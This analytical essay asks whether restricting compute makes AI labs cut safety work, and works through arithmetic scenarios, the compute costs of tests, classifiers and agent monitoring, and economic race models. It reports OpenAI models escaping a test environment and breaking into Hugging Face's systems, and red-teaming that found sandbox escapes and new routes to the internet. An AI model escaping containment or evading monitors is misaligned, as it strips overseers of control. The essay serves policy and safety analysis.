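# Does Compute Scarcity Make AI Labs Less Safe? The Case For and Against Restricting Compute

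## What the argument says, premise by premise

Governments can slow AI development by limiting how much computing power developers can buy. The United States does this to China through export controls, which ban the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries or require a license for it. According to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI and give the US more time to advance its own. Other proposals would restrict computing power at home, so that safety research can catch up with what the models can do.

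Either kind of rule might backfire. A developer with too few chips has to cut some of its work. If it cuts testing and safeguards first, a restriction meant to hold back dangerous AI makes the companies building it less careful.

Governments turn to computing power because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, anyone can count them, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because they are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues say governments could use their control over computing power to change the overall pace of AI progress, among other things. They also warn of unintended consequences,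 including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power. Their opening list of these consequences, which they describe as non-exhaustive, does not include the risk that developers cut back on safety.

### Compute and what a lab does with it

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres and electricity behind them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides the compute of frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models, among three uses. Inference is running a trained model, mostly for paid work such as answering customers' questions and writing their code. Capability research is training stronger models and testing better methods for building them. Safety work makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes testing them for dangerous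 abilities, training them to pursue the goals their developers intend, monitoring them in use, building safeguards against misuse, and researching all of this.

The three uses compete for the same chips. The AI lab Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the stock-market filing that Gan cites. While a chip is being used to test a model for dangerous behaviour, it isn't earning money or helping to train the next model. Gan's scenario gives 50 per cent of compute to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. The safety figure is an assumption, but it is close to Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026.

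Safety work overlaps with commercial and capability work. Making a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, which complicates any attempt to regulate the split between the two.

A lab cuts corners when it leaves out, shortens or weakens safety work that it would have done with more resources. It is hard to know what a lab would have done. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. But American companies were racing to get new models to market at the time, and a lab with twice the chips might be in just as much of a hurry. Two other complaints in the article have more to do with compute. Bigger tests use so much of it that building good ones is becoming too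 expensive, and researchers often share one rate-limited connection to a model, so they hit their usage caps before they can run a thorough evaluation.

### Several ways to be short of compute

Compute scarcity means a lab has less compute than it would buy or use at ordinary prices. It can result from a high price, a physical shortage, a legal ban, or a decision inside the lab about who gets the chips.

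A high price matters because compute is one of a lab's main costs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites reporting that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models. Still, a lab facing a high price can buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for, and it can raise money or spend less on other things.

Money can't quickly fix a physical shortage. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) described Anthropic as a company whose server capacity could not keep pace with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Gan notes from Anthropic's filing that the company gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the machines go into service. A lab that underestimates demand therefore stays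 short of compute for a while, even if it can afford more.

Under a legal ban, labs cannot lawfully buy the restricted chips at any price. Chinese labs are the obvious case. The Asia Society reported that Zhipu AI had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their earlier number after demand overwhelmed its servers, and that DeepSeek had repeated service problems. These problems look much like Anthropic's. Zhipu's immediate trouble was a surge of customers, so overloaded servers at a Chinese lab do not by themselves show how much of the shortage the law caused.

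A safety team can also be short of chips inside a company that has many. The shortage then reflects management's priorities. If executives give the team little compute while the company's total is growing fast, lifting an export control or a cap would probably not have given the team more. Such cases therefore don't show that company-wide scarcity harms safety, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does.

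A lab's shortage can also be absolute, meaning too little compute for its own plans, or relative, meaning less than its rivals have. The difference matters a great deal in the mathematical model of competing labs in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). Each lab buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Performance raises the lab's chance of winning the race, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. When the price rises equally for identical labs, all of them can afford less and none moves ahead. When only one lab gets a discount, it moves ahead, and if the discount is deep enough, it can stop worrying about its competitors and spend freely on safety. Export controls partly fit both cases, since they put Chinese labs behind American ones, but Chinese labs still compete with one another under the same restriction.

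The lab's response also needs two measures. The safety share is the fraction of its compute that goes to safety work, and the safety amount is the absolute quantity. They can move in opposite directions. If a lab doubles its compute in six months, the rate of growth in Gan's scenario, and its safety share slips from 5 to 4 per cent, its safety amount still rises by 60 per cent. In a shortage, a lab can cut safety work proportionally less than its other work, so that the share rises while the amount falls.

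### The four premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety work needs a lot of compute.
2. A lab short of compute cuts safety work more than it cuts other work.
3. Restrictions on compute make labs short in this way.
4. The safety lost outweighs the benefit of AI capability that advances more slowly or spreads less widely.

Therefore, restricting compute makes AI less safe.

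The premises concern different quantities. Premise 2 is about the share of compute that goes to safety. Combined with premises 1 and 3, it implies that the total amount of compute going to safety falls. The conclusion is about risk, which only premise 4 addresses.

If premise 1 is false, the rest of the argument hardly matters, because a lab can keep doing safety work that takes few resources through almost any shortage. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the testing that proposed safety rules would require. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. A big lab pays higher salaries and might spend $25 million to replicate their work, which would add about a thousandth to the $25 billion or more it costs to train a next-generation model.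 People at AI labs told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity and personnel. The estimate is persuasive for this sort of testing, but it doesn't cover alignment training or the monitoring that grows with every customer a lab serves, so premise 1 is probably true of some safety work and false of the rest.

Premise 2 does not follow from scarcity alone. A lab could cut everything evenly, or it could make customers wait, as Anthropic and Zhipu visibly did. The reason to expect safety to suffer most is competition combined with what researchers call the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. When the tax is high and a rival is close, every chip a lab assigns to safety makes it lose ground. Even so, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute can push identical labs towards more safety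 or less, depending on how steeply the cost of making a system safe rises with its performance. Theory doesn't settle which way the effect goes, so premise 2 has to rest on evidence about how labs behave.

Premise 3 fails if the restriction is ineffective. Chatham House calls the enforcement of American export controls leaky and says that smuggling has undermined it. The premise also fails if the restriction limits something other than a lab's total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), for instance, describes a limit on capability research alone, which drops from 66 to 20 per cent of a lab's compute in the paper's example. A lab under that rule keeps the same number of chips and can use more of them for other work.

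The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the hardest to test. Two points support it. First, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a slow, careless developer could be more dangerous than a fast, careful one. Second, a mild restriction may cause little delay. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that get more capability from the same chips. A loose cap might then reduce safety work and achieve almost nothing in return. The objection to both points is that a lab short of chips also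 does less capability research.

### A lab that loses half its compute

Some arithmetic shows how much that last fact matters. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, divided as in Gan's scenario, and a restriction leaves it with 50. It might cut all three uses evenly, or it might cut safety the most and give the difference to capability research. Suppose also that with 100 units the lab would have reached some dangerous level of capability in 18 months.

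| | Before | Even cut | Safety cut hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers (units) | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Capability research (units) | 50 | 25 | 26.5 |
| Safety work (units) | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Safety share | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Months to the dangerous level | 18 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| Safety knowledge by then, if half of learning needs no compute | 100 | 121 | 99 |
| Safety knowledge by then, if all learning needs compute | 100 | 100 | 61 |

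Under the even cut, safety research keeps its 5 per cent share of the lab's compute, but the amount halves. Capability research also slows. Gan assumes that its speed varies with the square root of its compute, so half the compute gives about 71 per cent of the speed. If the lab's compute does not grow in the meantime, the lab reaches the dangerous level after 25.5 months, which gives the safety researchers seven and a half more months to work, though with fewer chips.

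How much labs learn about safety in that time depends on how much of the learning requires compute. In Gan's scenario, half requires no dedicated compute, because a lab learns some things simply by studying the models it has deployed. The other half follows a separate square-root rule, which Gan applies to safety's share of compute. If we apply the rule to the amount of safety compute instead, a lab that makes an even cut learns at 85 per cent of its old speed. Because it has longer to learn, it has 21 per cent more safety knowledge when the dangerous model arrives. Even a lab that cuts safety from 5 units to 1 ends up with about as much safety knowledge as it would have had without the cut. But if all safety learning depends on compute, the even cut brings no gain, and the harsher one leaves the lab with nearly two fifths less knowledge.

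These are illustrations. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. Growth in the supply of chips also weakens the effect. When a lab's compute doubles every six months, halving the share that goes to capability research delays the end of Gan's 18-month scenario by only 4.1 months, which leaves less extra time for learning.

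Risk depends on more than safety knowledge. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates each month, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower progress adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, while safety knowledge reduces both. Under the even cut, the lab takes about 41 per cent longer to reach the dangerous level, so total risk over that period falls only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. The comparison is different for risk up to a fixed date, because after 18 months the slowed lab has not yet built its most dangerous model. People who disagree about premise 4 may be measuring risk over different periods.

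Suppose, finally, that premises 1 to 3 hold and premise 4 does not. A restricted lab then does less safety work than it would with more chips, and safety makes up a smaller share of its work. Policymakers should count this as a real drawback of restricting compute, and they could try to reduce it, perhaps by exempting compute used for safety testing. But it is no reason to expect the overall danger to rise, because the same shortage may delay dangerous models long enough to make up for the lost safety work.

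## How much computing power safety work takes

Whether a chip shortage can limit safety work depends on how many chips the work needs and how that need grows. Testing a model takes about the same computing power however many users it later has, while monitoring its use takes more with every request. If a lab loses half its chips and half its customers, it has half as much use to monitor but must still run the same tests.

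A crude rule of thumb gives the right order of magnitude for the computing power that safety work takes. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of its parameters, and training it takes about 6N. A test that runs to T tokens therefore takes about 2NT operations, once per model, and alignment training on D tokens takes about 6ND. If a smaller model with M parameters checks every token that the large one processes, it adds a fraction of about M/N to the computing power needed to run the large one. A monitor a fifth as big therefore adds roughly 20 per cent, however much traffic there is.

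### Tests before release

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers choose the number of tasks in advance, so the computing power they need doesn't depend on how many customers the model will have, but it rises with the size of the model and the length of the tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months, so tests have to get longer to stay hard for new models.

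Compute accounts for a small part of the cost of safety work. Scott Alexander put that cost at a thousandth of what training costs, starting from the budgets of nonprofits, which also pay salaries. Those budgets may miss some compute because labs sometimes give outside testers free access to their models, but the estimate would have to be many times too low to matter. The lab employees Alexander consulted for *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the full burden ten times higher, at 1 per cent, but most of that comes from complexity, staffing and delay, which more chips would do little to reduce. Alexander guessed that the next round of demands, for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1 per cent.

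Even investigating an emergency can cost little compared with a training run. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate. That is at most 0.06 per cent of Alexander's low estimate of $25 billion for a next-generation training run.

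Red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses, is becoming an exception. It used to depend mostly on people. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for finding ways around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an internal method that would find at least as much as its hundreds of bounty hunters combined. By October it had built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons safeguards, and declared the goal met. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the sealed environments in which it trains and tests new ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from one another. OpenAI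 calls this "high-compute red-teaming". Another week of searching might always turn up another hole, so a lab short of chips could easily stop too early.

### Alignment training

Training a model to behave as its developers intend takes more computing power for a larger model, because each step adjusts more parameters. It is hard to say how much more, because the same training usually makes the model more useful. Anthropic excludes work that improves both safety and capability from its count of safety compute. Dean and Larsen's scheme for public disclosure does the same, counting anything that improves capability as capability work. A lab's safety share of compute therefore omits much of its alignment training.

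The overlap also partly protects this work from cuts, because a lab that skimps on teaching its model to follow instructions ends up with a worse product, and customers notice. Training against rare or hidden misbehaviour brings in less money, so a compute shortage could do more damage there. None of the published figures shows separately how much compute that training uses.

### Classifiers that block misuse

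Labs also run classifiers alongside the models they sell. These smaller models check requests and answers for signs of misuse and block the ones that look dangerous, so they use more compute as traffic grows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, described classifiers trained on examples that a model had generated from written rules about what to allow, and tested them through thousands of hours of attempts to break them. The version it proposed for real use added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the guarded model. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to serve about a fifth fewer requests to make room for it.

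A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that used 3.5 per cent as much compute as the previous generation. If that generation used as much as the 2025 paper reported, the new one adds less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. A linear probe checks every exchange. The probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model produces anyway, so it takes almost no extra compute. A separate classifier, built from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then examines the exchanges that need a closer look. The system refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and no attacker found a single method that got even half-detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

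Such a saving comes from checking fewer exchanges. By the rule of thumb, a classifier a fifth as big as the main model adds 20 per cent to computing use if it checks every exchange, but only 0.4 per cent, plus the computing the probe uses, if it checks one in fifty. The method is public, so a lab with few chips can copy it. In 2025 classifiers were a good example of safety work that a compute shortage might stop. They no longer are, unless better attacks force labs back to classifiers that use more computing power.

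### Monitoring AI agents

Agents are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, for example by writing and running code. Another model can monitor an agent's actions and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Including the reasoning also gives the monitor more text to check.

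OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, varying with the type of work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system covers the riskiest work and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total compute the system covers. If it covered a tenth of the company's inference, the monitoring would use compute equal to 2 per cent of the company's total inference compute. The 20 per cent figure is unrelated to the fifth of its compute that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment safety team in 2023.

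The amount of work to monitor is growing fast. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 each. If monitoring costs 20 per cent as much as the work being monitored, covering all of it would cost more than $120 a day for the median researcher and more than $1,400 for each of the heaviest users.

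People can't take over the monitoring of AI agents when chips run short. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An automated monitor checked actions before the agents took them and stopped about one in 47,000. Other monitors checked transcripts afterward and flagged around 100,000 a week for a further check, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. A lab without enough computing power to run the monitors would have to leave most of its agents' work unchecked or rely on a smaller monitor that misses more. A first pass that uses little computing power, like the probe in the new classifiers, might reduce the total needed. But an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent, which is harder to catch than a request for a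 weapon recipe.

Safety work also delayed training at OpenAI. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its newest models intended for release. During that time, staff strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks. OpenAI was responding both to the breach and to test results on 7 August that left it unable to rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. By 23 October, OpenAI was describing how it would resume frontier training with stronger defences.

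A pause frees some chips, and OpenAI went on with smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products during its own. The company gave up time and what it called "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's chips could have paused just as easily, if it was willing to fall behind. OpenAI also had not solved the underlying problem, despite having plenty of chips. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

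### Interpretability and other research

Safety research doesn't require a fixed amount of compute. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, takes more compute when the model is larger because researchers have to run it, but they choose how many experiments to do. Some good research costs very little. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

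Any lab that trains large models can afford $18,000. But Anthropic acknowledged that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So researchers can look for methods on small models, but they need large ones to test whether the methods work at production scale, and those experiments compete directly with capability research for chips.

Agents may also change what limits safety research. While people run the experiments, a lab is limited mostly by how many researchers it has. If agents can run them, the number of experiments will depend much more on compute. Premise 1 will probably be truer of research in a few years than it is today.

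### What the published percentages measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that safety research used 6 per cent of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. In the part of that research and development based on AI, the share was about 12 per cent. IT之家 reported that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they exclude work that serves both safety and capability, as well as compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic also warns that compute is a poor measure of its overall effort, since safety research usually needs less of it than frontier training does. The figures also cover only one week, and a large training run in that week would have lowered the share even if the amount of safety work had stayed the same.

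| Figure | Where it comes from | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Anthropic, safety research | Compute for AI research and development in one week |
| 12% | Anthropic, safety research | The AI-based part of that research and development |
| About 20% | OpenAI, monitoring | Inference compute of the monitored work |
| 23.7% | *Constitutional Classifiers* | Inference compute of the guarded model |
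| 3.5% | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Compute of the previous classifier system |
| 0.1%, or 1% with delay and complexity | Alexander, testing | Cost of training one large model |

We can compare these figures by applying them to the lab in Gan's scenario, which uses 45 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers and 55 for all research. At Anthropic's 6 per cent, safety research would get 3.3 of the 55 research units. Running the 2025 classifiers on all customer inference would take another 10.7 units, while the newer ones would take about 0.4. Switching to the newer classifiers would save about three times as much compute as safety research uses.

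Dean and Larsen also give an invented example of what a lab might disclose. Safeguard classifiers get 4 per cent of all compute, research without a capability benefit gets 4 per cent, and serving customers gets 21 per cent, including 2 per cent that feeds back into training. In this example, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as the inference they guard, which is close to the ratio for the 2025 system and far above that for its successor.

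Alexander's estimate of a thousandth and OpenAI's figure of 20 per cent can both be right, because they describe different work. Alexander's estimate covers what recent American bills require, mainly tests before release, a published safety policy, reports to the government and protection for whistleblowers. A lab runs the tests once per model, and the rest is paperwork and management. OpenAI's figure is for a monitor that runs for as long as the models it monitors.

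### A large lab and a small one

Whether safety work takes a fixed or a proportional amount of compute matters most when labs differ in size, and they differ a great deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese labs Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose one lab has 1,000 units of compute and another has 100. Each uses 45 per cent to run models, and monitoring takes 20 per cent on top of that. Each also runs the same tests, which take 2 units. The rest goes to capability research.

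| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (units) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Running models | 450 | 45 |
| Monitoring | 90 (9%) | 9 (9%) |
| Test battery | 2 (0.2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Left for capability research | 458 | 44 |
| Time saved on an 18-month project by using the tests' compute for research | 1 day | 12 days |
| Time saved by using the monitoring compute for research | 47 days | 49 days |

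The tests need a fixed amount of compute, so they take up ten times as large a share of the small lab's compute as of the large lab's. Monitoring takes up 9 per cent at both. If the small lab loses half its chips, the tests' share doubles to 4 per cent and monitoring's stays at 9. The tests use more compute than monitoring only in a lab with fewer than about 22 units of compute.

The last two rows show how much a lab could gain by dropping the tests, using Gan's assumption that research speed varies with the square root of compute. For the small lab, the freed compute would bring its next model forward by 12 days. That is an upper estimate, because small labs often have smaller models, which take less compute to test, and outsiders such as METR may run some of the tests. Waiting for the results can easily take longer than 12 days. A lab that skips a month of testing gains a month however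 many chips it has, so hurry explains missing tests much better than a shortage of compute does.

Cutting monitoring is a bigger temptation, and about equally big for both labs. The small lab could use its 9 monitoring units to serve 20 per cent more customers, and the large lab could do the same with its 90. The temptation is strongest when a lab is turning customers away, so a rich lab that has sold more than it can serve may be more tempted than a poor one with spare capacity.

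### Which corners a shortage could cut

Agent monitoring is the safety work most exposed to cuts when compute is scarce. It takes a lot of compute, the amount grows with use, and a lab can reduce it gradually by checking fewer runs or using a weaker monitor, without anyone outside noticing. Large-scale automated red-teaming and safety experiments on full-size models are the next most exposed, because both compete with capability research for the same chips and neither has an obvious minimum. The parts of alignment training with no commercial value may be exposed too, but that is a guess without figures for how much compute they use.

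A shortage of compute is a poor excuse for skipping much of the other safety work. A lab that can train a frontier model has enough compute to run a standard battery of dangerous-capability tests, and the new kind of classifier should use very little of it. Publishing a safety policy, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers take almost no compute. When a lab doesn't do these things, the more likely causes are too few staff, a rushed release, or managers who don't think the work is worth doing.

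The effect on safety work also depends on why a lab is short of chips. A lab that can't afford them may also have to cut testers. A lab that is legally barred from buying them still has its money and can spend it on staff. The ban could still reduce monitoring, but it gives the lab no reason to skip the safety work that needs little compute and depends mainly on staff.

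## What economic models predict when compute becomes dearer

A chip shortage can reduce monitoring, automated red-teaming and large safety experiments, but the lab decides how much to cut them. Its decision depends on what else it could do with the chips and on what its rivals are doing. Economists have built several models of labs racing under this kind of pressure. The one by Jensen and colleagues is the most useful for testing premise 2, because its labs buy compute at a price that can rise.

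### A lab that buys safety and performance

Each lab in the model pays r for a unit of compute. It puts an amount Xs into safety work and an amount Xp into performance. Two equations turn compute into results:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how good the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast results grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its result.

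The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves the odds that it is safe, unless the lab does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance makes no difference to safety. A negative θ describes a product like a self-driving car, which hardly anyone will buy unless it is both capable and safe.

The labs compete for a prize worth 1. A lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of all the labs' performance added together, so a lab with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and every lab pays a cost d. If σ is the chance of no disaster, a lab's expected payoff is

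u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

In this version, any lab can cause a disaster independently, so if two labs are each 90 per cent safe, σ is 81 per cent. In the other version, only the winner can cause one. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing its own. In equilibrium, labs do less safety work than everyone else would want, because each lab keeps the whole benefit of its own performance but shares the harm from a disaster with its rivals.

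### When dearer compute makes identical labs safer

Putting the first equation into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ)

If a lab multiplies both amounts of compute by c, the extra safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by c^α and the extra performance compute multiplies them by c^(−θβ), for a combined factor of c^(α−θβ). Scaling up therefore makes the lab safer if α is greater than θβ. If α is smaller, scaling up makes the lab more dangerous and scaling down makes it safer.

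Claim 1 of the paper follows the same line. When the labs are identical, a higher compute price raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (A sentence in the paper's introduction has this the wrong way round. The equation and the numerical results both support the version given here.)

If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is a θ of 1. Suppose a lab has 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or a 90 per cent chance, and then halves its compute without changing the split between safety and performance. At a θ of 0.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. At a θ of 2, they rise to about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. In the second case, the lab is safer even though it uses half as much compute for safety, because its system is less powerful and the safety tax is high.

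This arithmetic holds the split fixed, and premise 2 is a premise about the split. The model's labs choose it for themselves, so the equilibrium conditions determine which way it moves. A lab adds safety compute until the last unit is worth only what it cost. That worth depends on how likely the lab is to cause a disaster, since a lab that is already 99 per cent safe has little left to gain. Write z for that likelihood, which is 1/(1 + s). For two identical labs with independent risks, the conditions give

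Xs / Xp = α(½ + d)z ÷ β[¼ − θ(½ + d)z]

The right-hand side rises with z, so labs put a larger share of compute into safety when they are more dangerous. The table shows the effect of doubling the price of compute in the simple case where d is 0 and labs lose only the prize in a disaster.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's chance of avoiding disaster, before | 90% | 90% |
| Compute halved, split held fixed | 88% | 93% |
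| Price doubled, labs choose a new split | 89% | 91% |
| Safety share before and after the price rise | 18%, then 20% | 25%, then 21% |
| Fall in safety compute | 46% | 56% |
| Fall in performance compute | 52% | 44% |

When labs are identical, more expensive compute makes AI safer in exactly the cases where the share of compute that goes to safety falls. At a θ of 2, for example, the labs cut safety compute by 56 per cent and performance compute by only 44 per cent, so premise 2 is true, but they still end up safer. At a θ of 0.5, the labs protect safety work, so premise 2 is false, and the danger grows slightly.

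This is a problem both for the argument against restricting compute, in which a falling safety share causes the harm, and for anyone who would judge a restriction by watching labs' safety shares.

Real labs might cut safety much harder than the model's labs do. Suppose the lab in the earlier example lost half its compute, cut safety from 5 units to 1, and cut capability research only from 50 to 26.5. In the model, its odds of a safe outcome would fall from 9 to 4.7 at a θ of 0.5, and from 9 to 7.6 at a θ of 2. At a θ of 2, a lab that halves its performance compute keeps the same odds if it keeps a quarter of its safety compute. Severe enough cuts to safety therefore make AI more dangerous whatever the safety tax is, but identical labs that stay level with each other after a price rise have no reason to cut that deep.

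### Labs that are not alike

Jensen and colleagues also lowered the price of compute for one lab while keeping its rival's price constant. Unless θ was low, a small discount made a disaster more likely, again because the favoured lab bought more compute and its performance increased more than its safety. As the discount grew, the effect reversed. Once the rival could barely compete, the favoured lab shifted its focus to safety, and the chance of a safe outcome went to 1.

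This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that plentiful compute makes a lab careful. But the lab is careful because it has a lead, and giving every lab the same discount would not create one. The result also depends on the prize being fixed in size. Jensen and colleagues say it is no longer strictly true if labs want better performance for its own sake, for instance because they want powerful AI sooner even without rivals. Labs that sell their models have a reason to want better performance regardless of rivals, since better models bring in more money.

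Discounts of ordinary size give less clear-cut results. The paper compares schemes in which a favoured lab pays half the normal price for compute. Suppose one lab is twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance. When the safety tax is moderately high, the best choice is to help the stronger lab, because a wider gap takes pressure off the leader. Helping the weaker lab narrows the gap, and both labs then skimp on safety to stay competitive. At a still higher tax, the best policy is to help neither. When the tax is low and either lab can cause a disaster, helping the stronger lab is worse than helping the weaker one, because it pushes the weaker lab to cut corners it otherwise wouldn't.

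Jensen and colleagues found that government help for the more careful lab works reliably only when the labs differ a great deal and only the winner can cause a disaster. In their example, one lab judges correctly how hard safety is to achieve, and the other thinks it is easier than it is. If the second lab is wildly overconfident, giving cheap compute to the first is always better. If the second is only slightly overconfident, helping the first can be worse than helping the second.

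When the careful lab is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, the better choice for many settings of the model is to help the *less* careful lab. A careless lab gives up more safety when it falls behind than a careful lab does. Discounts for the careful lab therefore make its rival cut corners, and the careful lab may be unable to make up for that. So the model offers little support for steering chips towards whichever company has a somewhat better reputation.

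### How far to trust the model

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each lab's choice in response to the others until no lab would change its choice. They repeated this for many settings and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. They describe the results as robust observations rather than strict mathematics. For identical labs, the equilibrium conditions are simple enough to check by hand, and they agree with Claim 1 at the values used above. The claims about unequal labs depend more on which settings the computer tried.

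The model changes the price of compute, while an export control or a legal cap limits the quantity. For identical labs, the split of compute comes out the same in both cases, because a lab divides its compute so that the last unit is worth the same in either use, whether it has a fixed ration or pays a high price. But the model doesn't include staff, so it leaves out the safety workers a rationed lab could hire with the money it can't spend on chips.

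Labs in the model also cannot enter or leave the race. Very expensive compute would probably drive out the weakest labs, and several models below suggest that fewer labs in the race means less risk. Jensen and colleagues warn against relying on the model in extreme cases where a lab might prefer to produce nothing.

My biggest doubt would be about the safety equation.

Jensen and colleagues' model assumes that safety grows smoothly with compute, as a power law. Researchers have measured that pattern many times for performance, but for safety Jensen and colleagues could cite only a few benchmarks. Some safety work clearly doesn't behave this way. For example, a lab that runs only half of its dangerous-capability tests may miss the one danger that matters. When safety work has thresholds like this, a modest compute shortage could do no harm, while a slightly larger one could do a lot.

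### The size of the lead

Older models of AI races leave out compute, but they explain why the gap between rivals matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking more risk. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

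If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, giving it a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, its rival has a 0.6 chance of a success worth 0.5 to the runner-up. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the leader's safety drops to 0.3.

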